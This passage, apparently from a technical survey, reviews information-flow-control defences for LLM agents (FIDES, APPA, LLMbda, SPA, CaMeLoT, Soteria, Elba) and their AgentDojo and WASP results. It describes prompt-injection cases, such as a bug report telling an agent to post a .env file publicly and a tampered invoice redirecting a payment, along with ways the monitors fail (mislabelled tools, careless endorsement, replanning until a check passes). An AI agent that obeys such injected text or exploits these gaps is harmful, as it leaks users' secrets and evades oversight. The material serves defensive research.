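Costa and colleagues prove that label tracking in the agent loop satisfies explicit secrecy, a property that does not cover what an observer learns from the agent's choice of actions. They consider noninterference too restrictive, because it would essentially forbid an agent that had read a secret from calling any tool with public effects.

Suppose the clinic's agent reads a diagnosis and sends out a public leaflet, stored earlier in a variable, only if the patient is ill. The leaflet's label allows anyone to read it, so the permitted-flow policy allows the call, but sending the leaflet reveals the diagnosis. An agent can reveal just as much by not acting. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) asked agents to clean up a list of real and invented private records, and the entries that an agent refused to delete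 showed which ones were real.

The trusted-action policy checks the label of the tool choice, so the weakness mainly concerns secrets. Garby and colleagues object that explicit secrecy is weakest when data and control are interchangeable, because control flow can then leak data efficiently. The proof for FIDES also treats the language model as deterministic, although a model's output is normally partly random.

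### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals in four simulated settings. They mainly used OpenAI's GPT-4o and repeated some tests with o1, a reasoning model, both of which are now old.

With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent without policy checks, and 21 against FIDES with its checks turned off. With the checks on, none succeeded against either agent. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues discounted them after inspecting the runs. Across their tests, the cases they discounted included calls that the monitor had blocked and messages that the policy permitted. They had also labelled a field untrusted whenever any attack in the benchmark used it, so the result shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but not whether a developer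 would label the right data.

The basic agent with checks is just as secure as FIDES. The variables are there to help the agent finish its work. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
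| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

On average, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent with checks, and 16 points more when both used o1. It did worse than the basic agent on travel tasks because GPT-4o struggled to use the variables correctly, while the checks didn't reduce the number of tasks the basic agent completed, since the policy allows many travel tools to run in an untrusted context. With o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

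Many of the failures were intended. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the trusted-action policy forbids. In other cases GPT-4o confused variable names or made a needless call that raised the context label. One task succeeded for a poor reason. The user wanted a new password if there had been a suspicious transaction, and the agent changed it after seeing a large payment, without opening its hidden description.

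### Counting approvals

In practice, an agent without label tracking often has to ask a person before each consequential action. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that earlier comparisons were unfair for this reason. They compared protected agents working alone with unprotected agents that would need unlimited approvals to be safe. Kolluri and colleagues instead measure

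$$\text{TCR@}k = \frac{\text{tasks completed with at most } k \text{ approvals each}}{\text{all tasks}}$$

and count the approvals needed over all completed tasks. An agent with labels needs approval only for calls that fail a policy check.

The agent Prudentia extends FIDES by telling the planner about the labels and policies. Before opening a variable, the planner is supposed to explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it intends to make afterwards. It then either opens the variable and accepts a higher context label, or asks the user to endorse the contents. If an email lists ten jobs that each require a consequential call, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving each call. That one decision covers all ten calls, so missing a malicious item in the list would also do more harm.

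These are the results on AgentDojo with o3-mini:

| Agent | Tasks completed without approval (TCR@0) | Approvals over all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, asks before every consequential call | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Basic, with labels | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES needed 36.8, though FIDES completed slightly more tasks (75.7% versus 73.2%). These counts assume that people approve every call in a successful run and stop every malicious one. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that people become careless when an agent asks too often, and leave the design of approval prompts to later work.

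On WASP, a set of browser tasks on imitation GitLab and Reddit sites, attackers diverted the basic agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the site and model. They never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. But the tasks were to comment on a post or upvote it, and the agent could do both without reading any untrusted text.

### FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework

In May 2026, Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. One report contains a hidden instruction to read `.env`, a file that holds passwords, and post its contents as a public comment. If the model follows the instruction, it can read the file, but FIDES then marks the context as private. The tool for posting comments accepts only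 public data, so FIDES blocks the comment or asks the user. The tool for changing files cannot run at all once the agent has read the untrusted report.

Microsoft notes that if a developer forgets to label a tool, this version of FIDES treats the tool's results as trusted and public, so a single omission can let an attack through. It also notes that once untrusted text reaches the planner, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops that text. To avoid this, the framework hides untrusted results in variables by default.

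### Recovering from a blocked call

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, look for ways to continue after a monitor blocks a call. They prove that if a call fails because the context is too untrusted or too secret, no further reading can help, since reading can only make the label more restrictive. APPA therefore searches for a permitted way to proceed and reports it to the agent:

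- The agent can complete a missing step, such as an earlier check that the policy requires.
- A person, a fixed rule or another model can approve that exact call, within limits set in advance. This leaves the context label unchanged, so the next call needs its own approval.
- Trusted code can transform the data, for instance by removing personal details, or determine a label that is missing.
- The agent can do the risky reading in a disposable copy of the conversation, called a child branch.

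A child branch starts with the parent's conversation and label. It can read an untrusted web page and return only a ticket number and a severity level from a fixed list. APPA discards the rest of the child's conversation, and the parent's label stays the same if the developer has decided to trust values of that form. The child can still return the wrong severity, and discarding the branch doesn't recall any email the child sent.

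Before running a call, APPA also computes the label that the call would produce. For example, a tool might read a confidential ledger and email it in a single call. A monitor that checks only the label before the call would allow this, because the context is still public at that point. Unlike Agent Framework, APPA treats results from unlabelled tools as unknown, and it blocks a call that depends on an unknown label if no trusted code can determine that label.

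Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA on the security benchmark AgentThreatBench and on 20 office scenarios of their own. No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs, and APPA completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, model and prompt. In the office scenarios with GPT-5.6 Luna, it completed 88% of tasks. Without the suggested ways to recover, it completed 35%, and without child branches, it completed 56.5%. No attack succeeded in either case.

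Two configurations of FIDES completed only 36% to 46% of the office tasks, and attacks succeeded in 26% to 35% of their runs. This is weak evidence against FIDES because Kravchenko and colleagues, whose corresponding author works for the software vendor Archestra, wrote those configurations themselves. Their policies also left out several things that the scenarios test, such as exact recipients and the order of steps.

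### A language for agents that write code

FIDES and APPA add checks around an agent's loop. Garby and colleagues wanted a guarantee for any agent that a programmer might write, including agents that generate code and run it. Their LLMbda calculus is a small functional language whose programs hold a conversation with a model:

| Operation | What it does |
|---|---|
| `send e` | adds a message to the conversation |
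| `recv` | gets the model's reply, reads it as code and runs it |
| `fork e` | runs `e` on a copy of the conversation, then returns to the original |
| `clear` | empties the conversation |

Every value has a label, and so does the conversation as a whole. Sending a message joins the message's label to the conversation's label. When the model replies with code, that code runs with the conversation's label as its pc. If the model has read an untrusted email, everything its code computes is therefore untrusted, regardless of how the email influenced the code.

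With `fork` and `clear`, a programmer can build a quarantined model instead of relying on one that is part of the system:

| Step | Label of the current conversation | Label of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| start with the user's request | T | |
| `fork`, then `clear` | T (empty copy) | |
| `send` an untrusted message with a question about it | U | |
| `recv` the answer | U | U |
| leave the fork | T (original) | U |

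This works much like LIO's `toLabeled`.

The no-sensitive-upgrade rule, applied to a conversation, lets a program send a message only if the pc label may flow to the conversation's label. If a program sends the model "Set x = true" only when a secret is true, the rule stops the run in which the secret is true. Garby and colleagues found that an earlier monitor for agents misses leaks through branches that a run doesn't take.

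### Noninterference when the model is random

A model can give different replies to the same prompt, so the theorem has to compare the probabilities of results. The probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the chance that the run hangs or the monitor stops it. Suppose that a program picks heads or tails at random and prints it, but the monitor stops the run if the result is heads and the secret is true:

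| | Heads | Tails | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| secret is false | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| secret is true | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two rows differ only because some runs stop before finishing, so a termination-insensitive definition should accept this program. Garby and colleagues first tried comparing only the runs that finish, but that would reject the program, because every finished run prints tails when the secret is true.

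They instead call two distributions μ and ν compatible if there is a third distribution ω such that, for every visible result *q*,

$$\mu(q) \le \omega(q), \qquad \nu(q) \le \omega(q), \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_q \omega(q) \le 1.$$

In other words, it must be possible to make the two distributions equal by letting more runs finish. In the example, ω assigns a probability of 0.5 each to heads and tails. If the program always printed tails when the secret was true, ω would have to assign at least 0.5 to heads and 1 to tails. Those add up to 1.5, but probabilities can't total more than 1, so the program would fail the test.

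Garby and colleagues prove that two runs of any LLMbda program have compatible distributions if their inputs differ only in data hidden from the observer. The statistical distance between the visible results is therefore at most the runs' average chance of producing no result. If both runs always finish, their distributions are identical.

In the proof, ω comes from running a modified version of the program, which skips a computation and uses a dummy value as soon as the computation's label becomes hidden from the observer. The modified program never uses hidden data, so its results have the same distribution for both inputs. It also produces each visible result at least as often as the original, because it skips hidden computations that might have hung or stopped.

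The proof assistant Lean has checked all of this, and the interpreter that calls the language model is also written in Lean. The theorem holds regardless of how the interpreter turns a reply into code, but it assumes that the program labels its data correctly. The tests used simulated tools written inside the language.

### Endorsement and the two successful attacks

Garby and colleagues prove that LLMbda's `endorse` operation can't weaken the guarantee for secrets, however often a program uses it. But endorsing data removes the integrity guarantee for that data.

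They tested the language with an agent called Randori on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Randori uses a model to write a program for the user's task and tries it out in an artificial world, where all data is harmless. Randori can therefore correct mistakes without reading untrusted data or carrying secrets from one attempt to the next. The finished program then runs on the real data with any endorsements already in it.

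The test combined 16 tasks with 9 attacks and ran each pair three times with each of three models, for 1,296 attacked runs in all:

| Model | Tasks completed, no attack | The same, without `endorse` | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | not reported | 281 of 432 | 2 |
| Qwen3.7-plus | 36 of 48 | 30 of 48 | 274 of 432 | 0 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 26 of 48 | 257 of 432 | 0 |

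Two thirds of the pairs are easy to defend, because the attack needs a tool that a program for the user's task would never call. The harder pairs account for 423 runs, including both successes.

In both, the user had told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent endorsed the contents and paid. Labels can't distinguish a genuine bill from a false one in the same file. Garby and colleagues say the monitor blocks this attack when the agent can't endorse. That follows from the rules, but they report the test only for the two models that had resisted the attack anyway. Without `endorse`, the agent also can't pay a genuine bill from a file.

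The language doesn't prevent a model from carelessly endorsing everything. But Randori's model writes its endorsements before the program reads any real data, so an attacker's text can't add more. Garby and colleagues suggest analysing these programs before they run.

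## Checking an AI agent's plan before it runs

Randori, the test agent for LLMbda, writes its whole program before it reads any real data. A checker could examine every branch before the first tool call, as a type system does, even though no programmer wrote the program. But the planner has to write the plan in a language that a checker can analyse, and ordinary Python has many of the features that make JavaScript hard to analyse.

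### Six kinds of step

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, designed an agent around a small language for plans. For each request, a language model reads the request and the list of available tools, then writes a complete plan using six kinds of step:

| Step | What it does |
|---|---|
| `tool` | calls a tool and stores the result; no other step can act on the outside world |
| `q-llm` | has a quarantined model turn text into data of a stated format |
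| `condition` | runs one of two lists of steps, depending on a test |
| `loop` | runs a list of steps once for each item in a collection |
| `retrieve` | loads a result that the agent stored during an earlier request |
| `display` | shows text or values to the user |

The language also forbids much of what programmers are used to:

- A step's inputs can only be constants, variables, parts of variables, or lists and objects built from these. There is no arithmetic and there are no user-defined functions, so the text of a step shows every value it depends on.
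- A test can only compare two values, look for an item in a collection, or ask whether a value exists. The planner has to nest conditions to express "and" or "or".
- A plan can't assign to a variable twice on the same path, and a variable created inside a branch or loop disappears at the end of it.
- Only `retrieve` can bring in data from an earlier request.

Because a plan can't reassign variables, no branch can change a variable that a later step reads, which removes the problem that made the naive monitor fail. The verifier therefore doesn't have to join the labels from two branches, and it needs only one pass over the body of a loop. A branch can still affect later steps through the outside world, for example by changing a file that a later tool reads. In that case, the verifier relies on the label the developer gave to the tool's results.

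A simple interpreter then runs the approved plan unchanged. If the verifier rejects the plan, SPA abandons the request without letting the planner try again.

### How the verifier checks a plan

Each value has a pair of labels, one for secrecy (L ⊑ H) and one for trust (T ⊑ U). Girrens and Wang order the trust labels the other way round, but the checks are equivalent. Constants in the plan get the label of the user's request, because the planner has read no untrusted data. The developer gives each tool *f* two labels. The first, in(*f*), is the most restrictive label its inputs may have, and the second, out(*f*), is the least restrictive label its results may have. A tool needs out(*f*) because it can return secret or untrusted data even when its inputs are public and trusted.

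The verifier goes through the plan in order, keeping a pc as the type systems do. For each step *s*, it computes

$$\text{eff}(s) = pc \sqcup \text{the labels of all the values that } s \text{ uses}$$

and applies these rules:

| Step | Check | Label that follows |
|---|---|---|
| `tool` | eff(*s*) ⊑ in(*f*), or the verifier rejects the plan | the result gets eff(*s*) ⊔ out(*f*) |
| `q-llm` | none | the answer gets eff(*s*) |
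| `retrieve` | the stored result must exist | the variable gets the stored label ⊔ pc |
| `condition` | none | both branches get the pc joined with the label of the test |
| `loop` | none | the body and the current item get the pc joined with the label of the collection |
| `display` | each item must satisfy the label of the user's screen | SPA replaces an item that fails with a redaction marker |

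The quarantined model can't make untrusted data trusted, because its answer keeps the label of the text it read.

### A plan to pay an invoice

One of Girrens and Wang's examples involves an invoice containing an attacker's account number. Suppose that the clinic's manager asks an agent to pay Acme's invoice if it is for 500 or less, and otherwise to alert the accountant. Written in simplified notation, the plan might be:

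```
1  invoice := tool find_invoice("Acme")
2  bill := q-llm("Extract the account and amount", invoice)
3  if bill.amount <= 500 then
4      receipt := tool pay(bill.account, bill.amount)
   else
5      notice := tool alert("accountant", "Check the Acme invoice")
```

The request is public and trusted, so its label is (L, T). `find_invoice` accepts any input and returns data labelled (H, U), because invoices are private and come from outside. The inputs to `pay` and `alert` may be secret but must be trusted, so their label is (H, T).

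| Line | pc | eff | What the verifier does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (L, T) | (L, T) | accepts the call and gives `invoice` the label (L, T) ⊔ (H, U) = (H, U) |
| 2 | (L, T) | (H, U) | gives `bill` the label (H, U) |
| 3 | (L, T) | | raises the pc to (H, U) for both branches |
| 4 | (H, U) | (H, U) | rejects the plan, because U ⋢ T |

The verifier checks the plan before the agent opens the invoice, so the verdict can't depend on whether the invoice is genuine. The verifier would also have rejected line 5, even though its arguments are constants, because untrusted data determines whether the alert is sent.

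The planner could try to save the payment by taking some of the details from the manager's request:

| Account comes from | Amount comes from | Does the payment depend on line 3? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| invoice | invoice | no | rejected, because both arguments are untrusted |
| request | invoice | no | rejected, because the amount is untrusted |
| request | request | yes | rejected, because the pc is untrusted |
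| request | request | no | accepted |

Only a payment that doesn't depend on the invoice passes.

Labels also persist between requests. If the manager only asks the agent on Monday to find the invoice and remember its details, the verifier accepts lines 1 and 2, and SPA stores `bill` with the label (H, U). On Tuesday the manager says, "Pay the invoice we discussed yesterday." The planner sees the stored result's format and the description it wrote on Monday, but not the contents, so an instruction hidden in the invoice can't reach it. The new plan would retrieve `bill` and pay it, but the verifier would reject the plan because the retrieved data is still labeled untrusted.

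### The cost in completed tasks

Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo and on a multi-query version that splits each of its 97 tasks into two to five requests. Each setting had 949 attacked runs, in which the attacker knew the correct sequence of tool calls for the target task. All runs used GPT-5.4 nano, a small model.

| Benchmark | Label check | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks |
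|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| AgentDojo | on | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Multi-query version | off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Multi-query version | on | 35.3% | 0.2% |

The 0.2% is about two runs. Girrens and Wang report that AgentDojo counted two runs as successful attacks even though the verifier had rejected the plan, so the true figure may be zero.

Girrens and Wang attribute most of the fall in completed tasks to plans like the one for the invoice, which pass a tool's untrusted result to a tool that requires trusted input. On the original AgentDojo, the check reduced the share of runs that got as far as executing a plan from about 81% to 37%. SPA has no way to endorse data, so it rejects these plans even when the user wants that flow. They suggest adding a limited form of endorsement, separate labels for the fields of a result, and separate requirements for each argument of a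 tool.

By itself, fixing the plan in advance stopped all but four of the 949 attacks on the original benchmark. In those four, a quarantined model read the attacker's text and its answer reached a tool that should have accepted only trusted data, which caused three unauthorised transfers and a password change. The label check blocked all four but reduced completed tasks by 24 percentage points. That seems too large a loss for blocking four attacks, but the benchmark's attacks were mainly hidden instructions, which a planner that never reads tool results can't follow. Without the check, an attacker who changed the account number on an invoice could still receive the payment.

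The multi-query test is also a weak test of delayed attacks. Even when Girrens and Wang turned off the label check and showed the planner the stored contents, only 0.6% of attacks succeeded. They say the attacks weren't designed to lie dormant and recommend developing some that are.

### Hiding the tools from the planner

SPA's planner normally reads the description of every installed tool, and a malicious supplier could write a description that influences the plan. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates such an attack on IsolateGPT, which runs each app separately to keep apps from interfering with one another. The paper's own system, also called ACE, first writes an abstract plan from the user's request alone that names the capabilities needed. It then matches these capabilities to installed apps, checks the resulting concrete plan against a lattice of labels, and runs the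 plan with barriers between the apps. ACE stopped every attack in InjecAgent, a benchmark of prompt injections, and the paper's new attacks.

SPA has an optional mode based on the same idea. In this mode, about three quarters of runs failed because SPA couldn't match the plan's hypothetical tools to the installed ones. It completed only 14.1% of AgentDojo tasks, even without the label check. These results may reflect SPA's matching method and small model more than they reflect ACE, which Li and colleagues say maintains high utility.

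### Checking the order of actions

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) extends CaMeL, an agent system from Google DeepMind. The paper describes CaMeL as a dual-LLM system whose planner first writes the whole plan in restricted Python. An interpreter then runs the plan, records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks a policy at each tool call. CaMeL therefore fixes the plan in advance but uses a monitor to check its information flows as it runs.

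CaMeLoT adds a check of the plan itself. It converts the plan into a graph of states, in which a conditional can go either way and a loop can repeat any number of times. It marks the states with facts, such as whether an argument is tainted and which tools the plan has already called. A model checker, nuXmv, then searches all paths through the graph for a violation of rules like these:

$$\mathbf{AG}(\textit{call\_send\_money} \Rightarrow \neg(\textit{recipient\_tainted} \lor \textit{amount\_tainted}))$$

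$$\mathbf{A}[\neg \textit{call\_isolate\_host} \;\mathbf{U}\; \textit{confirm\_host\_called}]$$

The first rule forbids any payment, on any path, with a tainted recipient or amount. The second requires the agent to confirm which computer has a problem before disconnecting it from the network. Rules can also require an action, such as eventually resolving or escalating every ticket the agent opens. A monitor that only blocks calls can't enforce this kind of rule, because the agent might still resolve or escalate the ticket at any point before the run ends.

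CaMeLoT could reproduce 22 of the 28 policies that CaMeL uses on AgentDojo. Nikolaou and colleagues set aside 22 tasks in which the plans did the wrong thing under both systems. The two systems agreed on 59 of the remaining 75 plans. CaMeLoT allowed nine plans that CaMeL blocked and blocked seven that CaMeL allowed. Most of these disagreements involved facts known only at run time, such as who can read a file. In a separate test on a security analyst's work, Nikolaou and colleagues deliberately chose rules that CaMeL can't easily express. CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans in that test, while a simplified CaMeL caught one.

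CaMeLoT's checks are weaker than SPA's against implicit flows because CaMeLoT tracks taint through values and omits branch conditions from its graph. If a plan calls `send_alert("duty doctor")` only if an untrusted message passes a test, a rule against tainted arguments would allow the call.

### Proving that a plan follows the rules

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, use Dafny, an automated program verifier, to check plans against a company's policies. Their plans are graphs of states with a condition on each branch, and every tool has a contract that states what it requires and what it guarantees. Consider a plan for cancelling an airline booking:

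1. Look up the reservation.
2. Work out how many hours have passed since the booking.
3. If 24 hours or fewer have passed, cancel the reservation; otherwise, refuse.

The policy also requires the agent to check that the passenger hasn't already flown. No path through this plan includes that check, so the verifier rejects the plan before the agent calls any tool. Soteria also checks that each call meets its tool's contract and that the plan can't get stuck.

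On 207 tasks with four language models, Soteria never broke a policy rule, and it completed 1.7 times as many tasks on average as the best alternative. Static checking explains only a small part of this compliance, because the language model that carries out the plan may depart from it. On the airline tasks, adding static checking reduced violations from 13 to 10 with GPT-5.4 mini and from 27 to 24 with Gemini 3 Flash. Violations fell to zero only when He and colleagues added a monitor that checks each call against the same rules. The tests measured compliance with policies, not resistance to prompt injection.

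### Policies as types

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) presents Elba, a system in which the agent writes its code in Haskell, the language used for LIO. A developer gives the agent a library of approved operations and states the type that its code must have. Code that contains a forbidden action, such as writing directly to a file, has the wrong type, so the compiler rejects it before it runs.

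In one example, the agent is allowed to add a citation to a bibliography only if the details come from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The library wraps each DBLP record in a type that the agent's code can't create, and the function that writes to the bibliography accepts only that type. None of Elba's 925 citations were false, compared with 19 of the 1,002 from an ordinary agent with web search.

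Elba uses LIO itself for information-flow control. The compiler ensures that the agent's code uses LIO's operations, but LIO checks labels at run time. A program can therefore pass the type check and still stop at a forbidden write.

| System | Checker | What it checks before the plan or program runs | What it leaves to run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPA | its own verifier | explicit and implicit flows, using each tool's labels | the format of each value |
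| ACE | its own static analysis | flows between apps, using a lattice | barriers between apps |
| CaMeLoT | nuXmv, a model checker | the order of calls, required calls and tainted arguments | CaMeL's policies, including who may read each value |
| Soteria | Dafny, a program verifier | tool contracts, progress and policy rules | the contracts and rules again, for each call |
| Elba | Haskell's type checker | whether the code uses only approved operations | information-flow labels |

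### What a plan can't know in advance

A complete plan has to contain every tool call the agent might need. This works for "pay the invoice if it is for 500 or less", because the planner can write both branches before seeing the invoice. It doesn't work for "read the bug report and fix the problem", where the report and the code determine what to do next. SPA's plans can loop over a list of unknown length, but they can't call a tool the planner didn't foresee. If a result lacks a field that a later step uses, SPA ends the request instead of revising the plan.

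Soteria makes a new plan at each turn of a conversation with the user, which costs more. With Soteria, an airline task on GPT-5.4 mini cost an average of \$0.125, compared with \$0.031 without any checks. On another benchmark, where one plan was enough for the whole task, Soteria cost \$0.033, less than the unprotected model's \$0.045.

An agent that replans after reading untrusted text can no longer treat the constants in its plan as trusted. Suppose the planner reads Acme's invoice and then writes a new plan to pay 480 to an account. The amount and the account both appear as constants in the plan, but the invoice may have supplied them. SPA's verifier could still check this plan soundly if it started with an untrusted pc and labelled every constant U, but it would then reject every tool call that requires trust. LLMbda does much the same at run time.

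Elba lets agents replan. An agent's code can call a new agent with the data it has just read, and the new agent's code must satisfy the same type or a stricter one. Zhou and colleagues tested the worst case by replacing the new agent's instructions with the attacker's whenever it read a poisoned message. No injection succeeded in 735 runs with each of four models, while between 16% and 42% succeeded with the policies turned off. This protection comes from LIO's run-time labels, because the type check alone doesn't account for what the agent has read.

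With policies on and no attacks, Elba completed 8 to 10 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks, depending on the model, while CaMeL completed 4 to 6. Elba took about three times as long because it calls the model again to replan as data arrives. Replanning may not explain why Elba completed more tasks, since the two systems enforced different policies. With policies off, they did about equally well (14 to 18 tasks for Elba and 13 to 17 for CaMeL).

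A static checker also rejects plans because of branches that may never run. Suppose that the manager gives the amount, and the clinic normally keeps Acme's account number in its own trusted records:

```
account := tool look_up_account("Acme")
if exists(account) then pay(account, 480)
else pay(bill.account, 480)
```

The test and the first payment use only trusted data, but the second payment takes the account from the invoice, so SPA rejects the whole plan. A monitor would allow the first payment and intervene only if the account was missing, but it could then stop the agent partway through its work.

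The number of harmless plans a checker rejects for this reason depends on how it analyzes conditions. CaMeLoT treats each test as if it could go either way, regardless of earlier tests. If a plan contains `if risky then confirm()` followed by `if risky then isolate()`, its graph includes a path that skips `confirm()` but calls `isolate()`, although no run can follow that path. Soteria tracks what each condition implies, so it can rule out such paths, but Dafny can't always complete the proof.

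Static labels also have to cover every result a tool might return. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a calendar entry, which is trusted if the user wrote it and untrusted if someone else did. CaMeLoT can't determine the author in advance, so it marks the entry as tainted. A monitor can label the entry when the tool returns it, based on who wrote it.

### Limits that a monitor shares

With the same labels, a monitor would also stop the payment on line 4 of the invoice plan. Both kinds of checker need endorsement to allow the payment, and that endorsement would also let a false invoice through, as in Randori's case.

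Both also depend on correct labels. If a developer marks the results of `find_invoice` as trusted, SPA's verifier accepts the whole plan, and a monitor allows the payment to the attacker's account. The policy rules must be correct too. He et al. spent a few hours on the rules for each benchmark and later had to correct some and add missing ones. Soteria's perfect record is measured against these rules, so it can't show whether any are still missing.

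A missing rule matters more if the planner can try again. CaMeLoT sends the planner an example of how its plan breaks a rule so that the planner can repair it. This happens before any tool call, so the message contains no text from an attacker. But Girrens and Wang designed SPA without such feedback so that the planner couldn't keep altering an unsafe plan until the verifier accepted it. Repeated attempts are safe if the rules cover everything that matters, but otherwise each one is another chance to produce a harmful plan that passes. The same problem arises with a monitor, because the planner can try a different call after one is blocked.

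Finally, an attacker who can't choose the agent's actions may still be able to prevent one. Suppose that a plan first summarises a supplier's message and then renews a patient's prescription. The renewal doesn't depend on the message, so SPA accepts the plan. But SPA ends the request if a tool fails, so a message that crashes the tool reading it also prevents the renewal. The planner can avoid this failure by putting the renewal first.
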